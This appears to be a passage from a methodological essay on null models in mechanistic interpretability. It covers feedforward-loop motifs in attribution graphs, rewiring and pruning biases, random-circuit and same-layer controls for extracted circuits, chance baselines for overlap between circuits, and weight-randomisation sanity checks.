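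Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) published a response in the same issue of *Science*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon (2004), also calculated how many small patterns should appear if connections depended only on distance, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. If edges have no preferred direction, there should be three feedforward loops for every feedback loop (a cycle of three nodes), regardless of the number of dimensions or how quickly connections become rarer with distance. The worm has about 22 feedforward loops for every feedback loop, and its strong connections form no feedback loops.

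A spatial model whose edges all favour one direction also has no feedback loops. But it predicts a ratio of about 0.8 to 1 between two four-node patterns, whereas the ratio among the worm's strong connections is 0.08 to 1. Itzkovitz and Alon conclude that simple geometry does not fully account for the worm's motifs.

This answers the claim that distance explains the result in the worm well, but it answers the general objection less well. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues used the grid to argue that rejecting a null model shows only that something it left out matters, and that selection for a function is just one candidate. They did not offer the grid as a realistic model of a nervous system, so ruling out one version of the spatial explanation doesn't change their argument. Later critics have gone further. *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* reports that common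 patterns are about as frequent in several large biological networks as in corresponding random ones, and *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) criticises implicit assumptions in the standard tests.

The growing network is the more worrying example for transformers because its edges all run from older nodes to newer ones, just as a transformer's edges run from earlier layers to later ones.

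### Triangles in a graph that only runs forward

Each of a triangle's three edges can point either way, which gives eight orientations. Two are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are feedforward loops. If the directions are random, a quarter of triangles are therefore cycles.

*Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks* (2025) uses a random graph in which this share is easy to vary. The nodes have a fixed order, and each edge points forward with probability *q*. A triangle is a cycle if the edge between its first and last nodes points in the opposite direction to the other two edges, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This probability is 25% when *q* is 0.5, 9% when *q* is 0.9, and zero when *q* is 1, in which case every triangle is a feedforward loop.

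*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) represents a transformer's heads and MLPs as a directed acyclic graph. Such a graph has no cycles, so every triangle in it is a feedforward loop. Rewiring that ignores the layers will turn some of a circuit's triangles into cycles, and the real circuit will then seem to have an excess of feedforward loops.

A graph of five nodes is small enough to check every possibility. Suppose each node sits in its own layer and connects to the next two, where they exist. The edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 2→4, 3→4, 3→5 and 4→5. This graph has three feedforward loops: {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. The table lists how many graphs each null model allows and their average number of feedforward loops if all are equally likely.

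| What the null keeps | Possible graphs | Mean number of loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of edges | 77,520 | 1.84 |
| Degrees | 13 | 1.31 |
| Degrees, and no two-way edges | 3 | 2.33 |
| Number of edges, all running forward | 120 | 2.92 |
| Degrees, with all edges running forward | 1 | 3 |

Under the plain degree-preserving null, the real graph has more feedforward loops than any of the other 12 graphs. But most of that advantage comes from the direction of the edges. Forbidding two-way edges, as Milo and colleagues do, leaves only three graphs. All three contain three triangles, and the two randomised ones have fewer feedforward loops only because one triangle in each is a cycle. The real graph's three loops are ordinary among graphs with seven forward edges, since 90 of the 120 have at least that many.

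The last row shows the opposite problem. Fixing both degrees and direction leaves only the original graph, so there is nothing to test. Larger graphs usually allow many more rewirings, but a small circuit spread over many layers may allow very few. It is therefore worth reporting several nulls, with the number of distinct graphs each one produced. Researchers in other fields already compare several nulls. *The Anatomy of Blame* (Devoto and Cipriotti, 2025) tested a network of 83 accusations among 21 organisations after the Grenfell Tower fire against four null models, with 999 draws from each.

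Keeping the degrees does not fully correct for direction in larger graphs either. Take a large, sparse random graph whose nodes have a fixed order, and in which each earlier node connects to each later one with a small probability *p*. Give each node a position between 0 (first) and 1 (last). A node at position *x* has outgoing edges in proportion to 1 − *x* and incoming edges in proportion to *x*. After rewiring that ignores the order, an edge from position *x* to position *y* has a probability of about 2*p*(1 − *x*)*y*, whichever node comes first. A feedforward loop needs three such edges, and averaging their product over all positions gives

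8*p*³ × 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 4*p*³/27

for each ordered choice of three nodes. In the real graph, the chance is *p*³/6, because only one ordering in six runs forward. The real graph therefore has 12.5% more feedforward loops than its rewired copies, although it is completely random apart from its direction. A null that keeps only the number of edges does worse, with a spurious excess of 33%.

Attribution graphs are also ordered by token position, because a feature in a language model can't affect anything at an earlier position. Suppose features are spread evenly over many positions, independently of layer, and every permitted edge is equally likely. The graph will then again contain about 33% more feedforward loops, on average, than a null that preserves only the layer order and the number of edges. This is because three features in different layers have positions in the same order as their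 layers with probability 1/6, whereas three separate pairs would all do so with probability 1/8.

The fix is to accept a swap only if both new edges still run forward through the layers and do not run backward in token position. A stricter version swaps edges only when they connect the same pair of layers. This also preserves the number of layers each edge spans, which is the closest transformer equivalent to distance on Artzy-Randrup's grid.

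### One free number

Fixing the degrees of a forward-running graph also makes most of a three-node motif analysis redundant. Because the graph has no cycles, the nodes on any path from A through B to C form a feedforward loop if A also has an edge to C, and an open chain if it doesn't. The number of such paths through B is its number of incoming edges times its number of outgoing edges, and rewiring changes neither. The total number of paths is therefore fixed, and each additional feedforward loop means exactly one fewer open chain.

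By the same argument, each additional loop also removes one pattern in which a node points to two unconnected nodes and one in which a node receives edges from two unconnected nodes. If the null keeps degrees and forward direction, the number of feedforward loops determines every other three-node count, so the z-scores of all the patterns that can vary are identical apart from their signs.

A table of enriched and depleted three-node patterns therefore contains only one independent result. Learning more requires examining patterns of four or more nodes, or the weights and signs of the edges.

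### From perceptrons to attribution graphs

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020) applied motif analysis to multilayer perceptrons in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, and reported that both learning and the choice of starting weights shaped the motifs. These networks connect only adjacent layers, so they cannot contain a feedforward loop. A null that keeps the layers and each neuron's degrees also fixes the count of every three-node subgraph, so any motif must involve at least four neurons.

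A transformer can contain feedforward loops because its residual stream lets a component affect a distant one both directly and through the components in between. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) notes that sources in its attribution graphs often influence a target along several paths of different lengths, and compares this to what the biologist Uri Alon, who co-wrote *Network Motifs*, calls a coherent feedforward loop. "Coherent" means that the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. For example, when a prompt asks about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas promote "Austin" both directly and through features for Texas.

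The comparison is a qualitative remark about individual graphs, with no claim about whether the loops occur more often than chance. It also doesn't extend to the loop's function in cells, where the loop ignores brief signals because one path is slower than the other. An attribution graph describes a single pass through the model and has no comparable delay.

The definition of an edge can determine whether such a graph contains any feedforward loops. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain why attention heads attend where they do. To track which heads carry each effect, they extract features from the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. A feedforward loop needs an edge that skips a layer, so these graphs have none. The model still has shortcuts, but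 these graphs show them as chains of features that pass information from one layer to the next.

### What the published topology studies measured

Several published studies measure the wiring of circuits or attribution graphs, usually without counting feedforward loops by name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) comes closest to doing so. It reports clustering, the average share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other, ignoring edge direction, for circuits extracted from five Pythia models. Since a circuit has no cycles, every triangle this measure counts is a feedforward loop.

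It also reports density, the share of all possible directed edges that exist. An acyclic graph can have at most half of these edges, so the share of node pairs that are connected is twice the density. A random graph with the same number of edges should have clustering roughly equal to that share.

| Model | Density | Expected clustering | Measured clustering | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
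| Pythia-70m | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.714 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.703 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.685 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.065 | 0.130 | 0.564 | 4.3 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.543 | 7.5 |

The circuits are therefore much more clustered than random graphs with the same number of edges. Hubs could explain this, but edge direction can't, because the measure ignores it. Suppose every component in a circuit connects to the same two hubs, and the hubs connect to each other. A component with five connections then has ten pairs of neighbours, and seven of those pairs are connected because they include a hub. That alone gives a clustering of 0.7. The token embeddings and the final output are plausible hubs, since many components read from one and write to the other. A degree-preserving, layered null would show how much of the clustering remains after accounting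 for hubs and layers.

Which model a circuit came from accounts for 93% of the variation in density and 68% of the variation in clustering, so a comparison of feedforward loops between two models will mostly reflect differences in density unless it corrects for them.

The same correction matters for a study of attribution graphs by Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. They gave a Llama model questions together with retrieved documents, and built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. The graphs of correct answers were denser and had longer paths. Among their sets of three nodes, fewer had no edges at all, and more had two nodes that both pointed to a third. Guo and colleagues interpret this as more structured reasoning. (They also describe the second pattern as one node distributing information to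 several others, which is the reverse of how they define it.)

A difference in density alone would produce both three-node results. In a random forward-running graph where a share *p* of pairs are connected, (1 − *p*)³ of all triples have no edges, and *p*²(1 − *p*) have two unconnected nodes that both point to a later third. Increasing *p* from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the first share from 51% to 34% and nearly doubles the second, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Average degree also rises with density, and the longest path usually gets longer. Guo and colleagues compare graphs for correct answers with graphs for incorrect ones, not with randomised graphs, so the several structural differences they report might mostly reflect a single difference in density.

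Their graphs do contain useful information. A classifier trained on them predicted whether an answer was correct 11.5% better on average than the model's own judgement. An intervention that mainly strengthened attention to the question and weakened early attention to the documents also raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on questions with both relevant and distracting documents. But this intervention changes the flow between whole regions of text, so it doesn't test whether any small wiring pattern matters.

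Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to detect faulty steps in a model's written reasoning. On arithmetic, their classifier scored 92.5 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 50, while the best method that did not use the graph scored 76.5. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the scores were 70.2 and 62.6. The classifier's inputs include the graph's density and measures of how central each node is, but also the number of active features, their activations and the model's confidence in its next token. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether wiring matters once size and activity are known. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some of the faulty reasoning by intervening on individual features, which is causal evidence about what those features do but not about the pattern of connections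 around them.

### Checking a z-score of 25.7

One early-2026 draft reports the full motif analysis on attribution graphs. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post, and no general finding should rest on it, but its numbers are useful for practising how to check a null. The author compared each of 99 graphs with 1,000 rewired copies. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in all 99, with a mean z-score of 25.7.

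According to the draft, the null kept each node's degrees and allowed edges to point only downstream. But the draft also lists cycles and patterns with two-way edges as "depleted", with mean z-scores of −15 to −17 for the main two-way patterns. That null could not produce these scores, because when edges point only downstream, neither the real graph nor its randomised copies can contain a cycle or a two-way edge. The null mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the z-score is zero divided by zero. A score of −15 requires copies with many two-way edges, so at least some of the rewiring must have ignored direction.

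The results for open chains support the same conclusion. The draft reports that chains were enriched in 97% of the graphs, with a mean z-score of 19.8. When node degrees are fixed and all edges run forward, each extra feedforward loop means one fewer open chain, so the two patterns cannot both be enriched.

The z-score of 25.7 therefore includes any excess that comes from direction alone. In the sparse random graph described earlier, that excess was 12.5%. If the standard deviation of the loop count is roughly the square root of its expected value, as it is in sparse graphs, a 12.5% excess gives a z-score of 2.3 when the expected count under the null is 350, 6.6 when it is 2,800, and about 26 when it is 42,000. A random forward-running graph with 300 nodes and 10,000 edges has about 49,000 loops. The draft's graphs had up to 433 nodes and 31,265 edges, so direction could plausibly explain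 a large part of the result.

A z-score is not an effect size, because it rises with the size of the graph even when the proportional excess stays the same. In the draft, the rank correlation between a graph's number of edges and its z-score for feedforward loops was 0.86, so ranking the graphs by z-score would largely rank them by size.

A motif's z-score can grow with the size of the network even when the larger network just contains more of the same wiring. Milo and colleagues analysed three chips that multiply fractions, with 122, 252 and 512 nodes. The chips contain 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops, while rewired copies of each contain 1 ± 1. The z-scores are 9, 18 and 38, so they roughly double each time the chip doubles in size. Milo and colleagues also require a motif's count to exceed its null mean by at least 10%, however large its z-score. That rule would remove many trivial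 results in dense graphs, though not the 12.5% excess that comes from direction.

*Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004) compares networks of different sizes using a significance profile, which is the list of z-scores for all patterns, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. The draft does the same, and the correlation of its scores with edge count falls to −0.02. But with a null that actually kept degrees and direction, all the three-node z-scores that can vary would have the same magnitude. Rescaling would remove that magnitude, so any two graphs with more loops than expected would have the same profile. A better measure of effect size would be the share of all paths from A through B to C that a direct edge closes, reported next to the same share in the null.

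### Prune the null as well

Researchers usually prune attribution graphs before counting anything in them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This pruning can create feedforward loops by itself.

Suppose that node C strongly influences the output, and that A and B are among its strongest inputs. Pruning keeps both. Because B feeds C, pruning also keeps B's strongest inputs, and if A is one of them, A, B and C form a feedforward loop. This can happen even if the weights are random, as long as the pruning rule follows influence backwards from the output. Rewiring the pruned graph breaks up such loops without repeating the selection that made them, so the real graph appears to have more feedforward loops than chance would produce.

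Pruning also makes it harder to compare graphs. *DifFRACT: Diffusion Feature Reconstruction and Attribution for Circuit Tracing* (2026) builds attribution graphs for an image generator that processes text and images in separate streams. It uses the same pruning thresholds for both streams, 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. The graphs for text features were smaller than those for image features before pruning but larger afterward, with a median of 493 nodes against 310. A difference in raw loop counts between the two groups could therefore come entirely from pruning.

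A fairer null starts from the full graph. The researcher shuffles the weights among edges that connect the same two layers and the same two token positions, prunes each shuffled copy with the rule used for the real graph, and then counts loops. The pruned copies will differ somewhat in how many nodes and edges they have, so the share of closed paths is a better statistic than the raw count. If the real graph still has a larger share than its copies, the pruning rule and the overall distribution of weights are not enough to explain it. Rewiring the pruned graph while keeping its degrees and direction is a narrower test of whether the graph's hubs are enough to explain the larger share.

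## Does an extracted circuit differ from a random set of components?

Extracted circuits usually preserve a behaviour much better than random sets of components of the same size. This test is easy to pass because researchers select circuits for this property, and stricter comparisons give mixed results. Measuring the overlap between two circuits needs its own baseline, since two random sets will also share some components.

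### Extracting a circuit

Extracting a circuit means ablating parts of a network and keeping those that a behaviour depends on. When a researcher removes a connection, the component it feeds still needs an input. That input can be zero or the signal that the same connection carries on a slightly altered prompt. In the greater-than task, for example, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the rest of the sentence the same but removes the requirement that the number be above 73.

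Circuit extraction produces a subgraph with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the subgraph's output matches the full model's. The original study of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small reported a score of 0.2, but Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that nobody can tell how good this is without a reference point. The scores of random subgraphs can serve as that reference point.

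### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues built a strict test for each of three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs the task as well as the full model, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary edges.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model on individual inputs, which should be about half the time if the two are equivalent. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still depend on the full model's scores. Its null distribution comes from shuffling the full model's scores across inputs.

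To build a reference set of useless edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They draw 10,000 such edges for each circuit in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. A circuit edge counts as unnecessary if the effect of removing it is clearly no larger than the effects recorded for 90% of the random edges, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

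The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four came from trained models: an induction circuit in a two-layer model, a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small.

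| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit outscored the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Same performance by design |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

The equivalence failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the test ignores how much the circuit's score differs from the model's. A circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every input would fail completely.

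Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the data did not reveal a failure, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a dependence score of 0.001, the same to three decimals as the IOI and documentation circuits, which failed. The induction data consisted of 40 passages of text, so limited data may have helped the circuit pass. The documentation circuit's minimality is also in doubt because, according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.

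The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little change in faithfulness.

### How large should the random circuits be?

Two looser tests compare the circuit with whole random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the real circuit is more faithful, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by combining random walks from the model's input to its output until the circuit had a chosen number of edges. They drew 100 for each comparison. To pass, the real circuit must significantly exceed a 90% success rate, which means beating at least 96 of the 100.

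The size of the random circuits determines how hard the sufficiency test is. Small random circuits rarely contain a working path for the information the task needs, so almost any deliberate selection will beat them. A larger random circuit may match the extracted circuit simply because it contains that circuit. A random circuit that includes every component is the full model, so no extracted circuit can match the model's behaviour more closely.

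Beating random circuits that include 90% of the model is less impressive when the real circuit is large, because nearly all the random circuits will be missing some of its edges. If a random circuit includes each of the model's edges independently with probability 0.9, it will contain all of a 5-edge circuit 59% of the time, but all of a 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time. The figures will be somewhat different for circuits built from whole paths.

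The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. This doesn't make the first two better, since the other two are relatively small. Shi and colleagues suggest a fairer standard. If a circuit is the whole mechanism, random circuits should match it only about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this standard than the documentation circuit, although the two did similarly on the sufficiency test.

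The result of a partial necessity test can depend on which edges the random circuits may use. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits used only edges outside the real circuit, but the documentation circuit failed when the random circuits could use any edge in the model. The first version is easier to pass because the random circuits can't include the real circuit's own edges.

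In the necessity test, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit for the IOI and greater-than tasks. This happened only when the replacement signals came from altered prompts, not when they were zeros. Replacing every signal amounts to running the model on the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's signals mixes two prompts in a way the model would never normally encounter. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

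### Controls from the same layers

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) draws random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, because some layers matter more than others. The study tests Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three language models with about a billion active parameters each. OLMoE uses only some of its parameters for each token. The four tasks are IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city.

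For each task, Xu picks the five heads whose attention best fits a pattern that the task seems to need. On IOI, for example, mover heads attend to the correct name and inhibition heads to the wrong one. Xu then replaces the heads' outputs with their averages and measures the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu does the same to five other heads drawn at random from the same layers, using ten separate draws. The table shows some of the results, with z-scores calculated from Xu's means and standard deviations.

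| Task and model | Chosen heads | Accuracy change, chosen heads (points) | Accuracy change, random heads (mean ± SD) | Ratio | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater-than, Pythia | Attend to the start year | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | Infinite | Undefined |
| IOI, OLMoE | Mover | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | −3.4 |
| IOI, Pythia | Inhibition | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | −3.9 |
| IOI, OLMo | Inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | −2.7 |
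| IOI, OLMo | Mover | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Sequences, OLMo | Attend to the current item | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Sequences, Pythia | Attend to the current item | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

Xu measures specificity by the ratio of the two accuracy changes, which is unstable because the denominator can be close to zero. OLMoE's mover heads have a ratio of 34 mainly because the random heads happened to average −0.5. Pythia's inhibition heads have a much lower ratio but stand out slightly more from their null distribution. Using only one random draw can make the ratio even less reliable. In Xu's first run, a single random set from OLMo raised IOI accuracy by 5 points, so the inhibition heads' specificity looked infinite. With ten draws, the ratio was 4.8.

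In the sequence task, the chosen heads were in the earliest layers. All five of OLMo's were in the first layer, where removing any five heads is very destructive. In Pythia, removing the chosen heads reduced accuracy by 38 points, but removing one random set reduced it by 73. Xu concludes that the same-layer control is too variable to be a tight null for such heads, and puts more weight on results for heads spread across several layers.

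The control still showed that most of the damage in OLMo came from removing first-layer heads, whichever ones they were. A control drawn from the whole model would probably have hidden this and made the chosen heads look highly specific. OLMo's 1.4-fold difference is 1.3 standard deviations, which is within ordinary chance variation, although Xu describes it as real. OLMo also has only 16 heads per layer, so after five are chosen, the random sets are drawn from the remaining 11, and any two sets share more than two heads on average.

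A circuit can also differ from random heads in that removing it improves performance. On the city task, removing Pythia's five chosen heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 8 points. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt and only secondarily to the relevant city. These heads were interfering with the task, which would not show up in a test that checks only whether removal lowers accuracy.

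### What the control leaves out

Circuits made of features at particular token positions need controls matched on position as well as layer. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes one attribution graph at several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive at every threshold. In one example, this left 625 of 25,478 edges. To test whether the circuit matters, Parekh zeroed a random half of the model's activations, restored those at the circuit's layers and positions, and measured how much the correct answer's score recovered. One control restored random locations, and the other restored locations outside the circuit with a matching mix of layers and position types.

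Over 20 prompts, average recovery was 19.4 for the circuit, 6.8 for random locations and 1.6 for matched locations. The circuit had higher recovery than the random locations on 18 prompts (p = 0.0004) and the matched locations on 17 (p = 0.0026). The abstract instead gives p = 0.0004 for the comparison with matched locations.

The matched control recovered less than the random one, although we might expect it to be harder to beat. A likely reason is that the matched control excluded the circuit's locations, while the random one could include some of them. Shi and colleagues' two reference sets differ in the same way. Matching on layer makes a control harder to beat and excluding the circuit makes it easier, so a study needs to report both choices.

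The result also depends on how Parekh disrupted the model. When Parekh replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead of zeros, the circuit beat the random control on 12 of 20 prompts and the matched control on 13, but neither result was significant. Average recovery was still higher for the circuit, so the effect may be real but concentrated in a few prompts. Both versions test only the circuit's locations, not whether its edges are correct.

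Another kind of control uses a circuit for the wrong task. Sheng and Fu tested whether a model that predicts steps of formal proofs could handle compound proofs using only its circuits for simple ones. In a network with no sparsity constraint, keeping only the circuits for the right simple proofs preserved 93% of the correct predictions on compound proofs. Circuits for the wrong simple proofs preserved 77%, and random sets of components matched for size, layer and type preserved 30%. Most of the advantage over random sets therefore did not depend on the particular proof steps, and may come from components that handle the format shared by all the proofs.

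Removing the components found only in the compound circuits mainly hurts compound proofs. Sheng and Fu also ran a matched control for this result, removing the same number of other components, matched for type, layer and importance score. This reduced accuracy on compound proofs to almost zero and badly damaged accuracy on simple ones, so the components unique to compound circuits were much less important overall than the matched ones. They were more selective for compound proofs than the matched components on three of the five tasks, about equally selective on one and less selective on the other.

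### How much overlap would chance produce?

Researchers often compare two circuits by listing the most important components in each and counting how many appear on both lists. Suppose each list contains ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. If both lists are chosen at random, each head on the first has a 10/144 chance of being on the second, so the expected overlap is 10 × 10/144, or about 0.7 heads. The lists have no heads in common 48% of the time, exactly one 38% of the time, and three or more about 2% of the time.

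One shared head is therefore no evidence of a shared circuit, while three would be fairly surprising. But if both circuits use only heads from the last three layers, there are just 36 candidates, so the expected overlap rises to 2.8 heads and three shared heads would be ordinary.

Sheng and Fu measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For two random lists of ten heads from GPT-2 small, it averages about 0.04. Their own model has 1,024 heads. They compared an ordinary ("dense") version with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero, using prompts that both versions solved and prompts that they narrowly failed. They compared the top ten attention heads and the top ten groups of connections, each containing connections of similar type in the same layer.

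| Top-ten list | Prompts | Observed overlap | Uniform random baseline | Score-weighted random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection groups | Solved | 0.163 | 0.126 (p = 0.04) | 0.155 (p = 0.32) |
| Connection groups | Near misses | 0.142 | 0.117 (p = 0.10) | 0.137 (p = 0.39) |
| Attention heads | Solved | 0.666 | 0.199 (p < 0.001) | Not used |
| Attention heads | Near misses | 0.554 | 0.185 (p < 0.001) | Not used |

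The uniform baseline draws every candidate with equal probability. The score-weighted baseline is more likely to draw groups with high scores in the relevant version of the model. The overlap between connection groups on solved prompts is nominally significant against the uniform baseline but not against the score-weighted one.

A result near this baseline shows only that the top-ten lists agree no more than we would expect from the scores. The two versions may still have something in common. If both give high scores to the same groups, the score-weighted draws will tend to pick those groups for both, so the baseline already includes some of the agreement it is supposed to test.

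Similar raw overlaps can also have very different chance levels. When Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with a version with 90% of its weights at zero, the overlap on solved prompts was 0.167, almost the same as before, but the score-weighted baseline was only 0.109. Even a high overlap may be close to chance. Extracting circuits twice from the 75%-sparse model gave overlaps of about 0.8, while random selections from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77, evidently because there were so few candidates that any two lists of ten would be similar. Comparing the full rankings was more informative, because their agreement was 0.86 to 0.88, against about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

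### Breaking ties at random

The overlap of 0.666 between attention heads, about eight shared heads out of ten, was mostly an artefact of how the code handled ties, even though it was well above its random baseline.

Sheng and Fu scored each head by the number of connections through it, and many heads tied. The code filled the last places on each list with whichever tied heads came first in its numbering. When they chose at random among tied heads instead, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028 (about half a head) on solved prompts and from 0.554 to 0.027 on near misses.

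In the extreme case where all 128 heads in a layer tie for first place in both versions, the code will list heads 0 to 9 each time, and the two lists will overlap perfectly. With random tie-breaking, they would share about 0.8 heads on average (10 × 10/128).

The original baseline could not detect this because it drew its random lists from heads that the same tie-breaking rule had already selected. It showed that the observed lists agreed more than random lists from that pool, but not why. As with pruned graphs, the null data has to go through the same selection as the real data, including tie-breaking.

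Sheng and Fu also ranked heads by the damage from ablating each one. Across nine tasks, the top-ten lists for the dense and 75%-sparse models had an average overlap of 0.00585. A single shared head across all nine pairs of lists would give this average. Randomly chosen lists would share about 0.9 heads in total, on average.

### Different circuits with the same function

Almost no overlap between two networks' heads is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Heads within a layer, like MLP neurons, can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two separately trained networks could implement the same algorithm with differently numbered heads and overlap no more than expected by chance. Comparing the heads' roles avoids this problem.

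Low overlap can mislead even within a single network, where the numbering is fixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows this with a copying task. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D, the model must later complete A B C with D. The prompts used random words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of them. The study extracted three circuits for each combination of model and word set, giving 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

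The circuits from different bands contained different edges, and those for rarer words were larger. The models still seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, because the edges found in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the bands' representations were interchangeable.

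Repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits with the same function. One explanation is redundancy. If either of two routes can carry the information, a method that removes edges one at a time will delete whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other. A small change in the prompts can change which route is kept.

This is a negative result, so it matters whether the tests could have found a real difference. As a positive control, the study trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same extraction and comparison procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 (on a scale from 0 to 1), depending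 on the model. The tests could have missed smaller advantages, as well as differences between token positions or between features within a component.

How a study runs its circuits also affects the result. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected edge. In the copying experiments, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. This effectively tests a much larger circuit than the one reported, so differences between circuits seem to disappear. It also distorts comparisons with random subgraphs, unless each random subgraph gets the same extra connections and still matches the real circuit in size after they are added.

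A researcher needs more than low overlap to claim that two circuits are different mechanisms. Within one network, they can test the claim directly by running each circuit on the other's inputs. If both circuits work equally well on both sets of inputs, the different edges are probably two selections from a redundant network. If each circuit works only on its own inputs, the case for separate mechanisms is much stronger.

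## How much structure does an untrained network already show?

The random circuits in the previous section all came from trained networks, but a network with random weights also shows a good deal of structure. Automated tools find explainable features in it. If a researcher trains only its embeddings, its random layers can do modular arithmetic and look up values in a list. So finding such structure in a trained network does not show that training put it there.

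### Randomise the weights and see whether the explanation changes

The test began with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an image classifier's decision supposedly depends on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

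Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps barely changed even when every layer was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Two other methods produced maps in which the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pixel scores did not keep their signs. These methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's outline appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

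*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomisation test to rank methods. A map of pure noise passes easily because two noise maps don't resemble each other. An accurate map should also change only a little if randomisation changes the network only a little. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals around each layer, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test, was also better than the gradient methods at predicting which parts of an image matter when covered up.

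The test is therefore better at ruling out an explanation than at supporting one. The point about skip connections also applies to transformers, because the residual stream carries each token's embedding past every layer, even if the layer has learned nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for extracting features from language models. An SAE is a small network that represents a layer's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder computes which features are active and how strongly. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activations. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, which is 262,144 per layer for Pythia-6.9b, and allowed 32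 to be active at a time.

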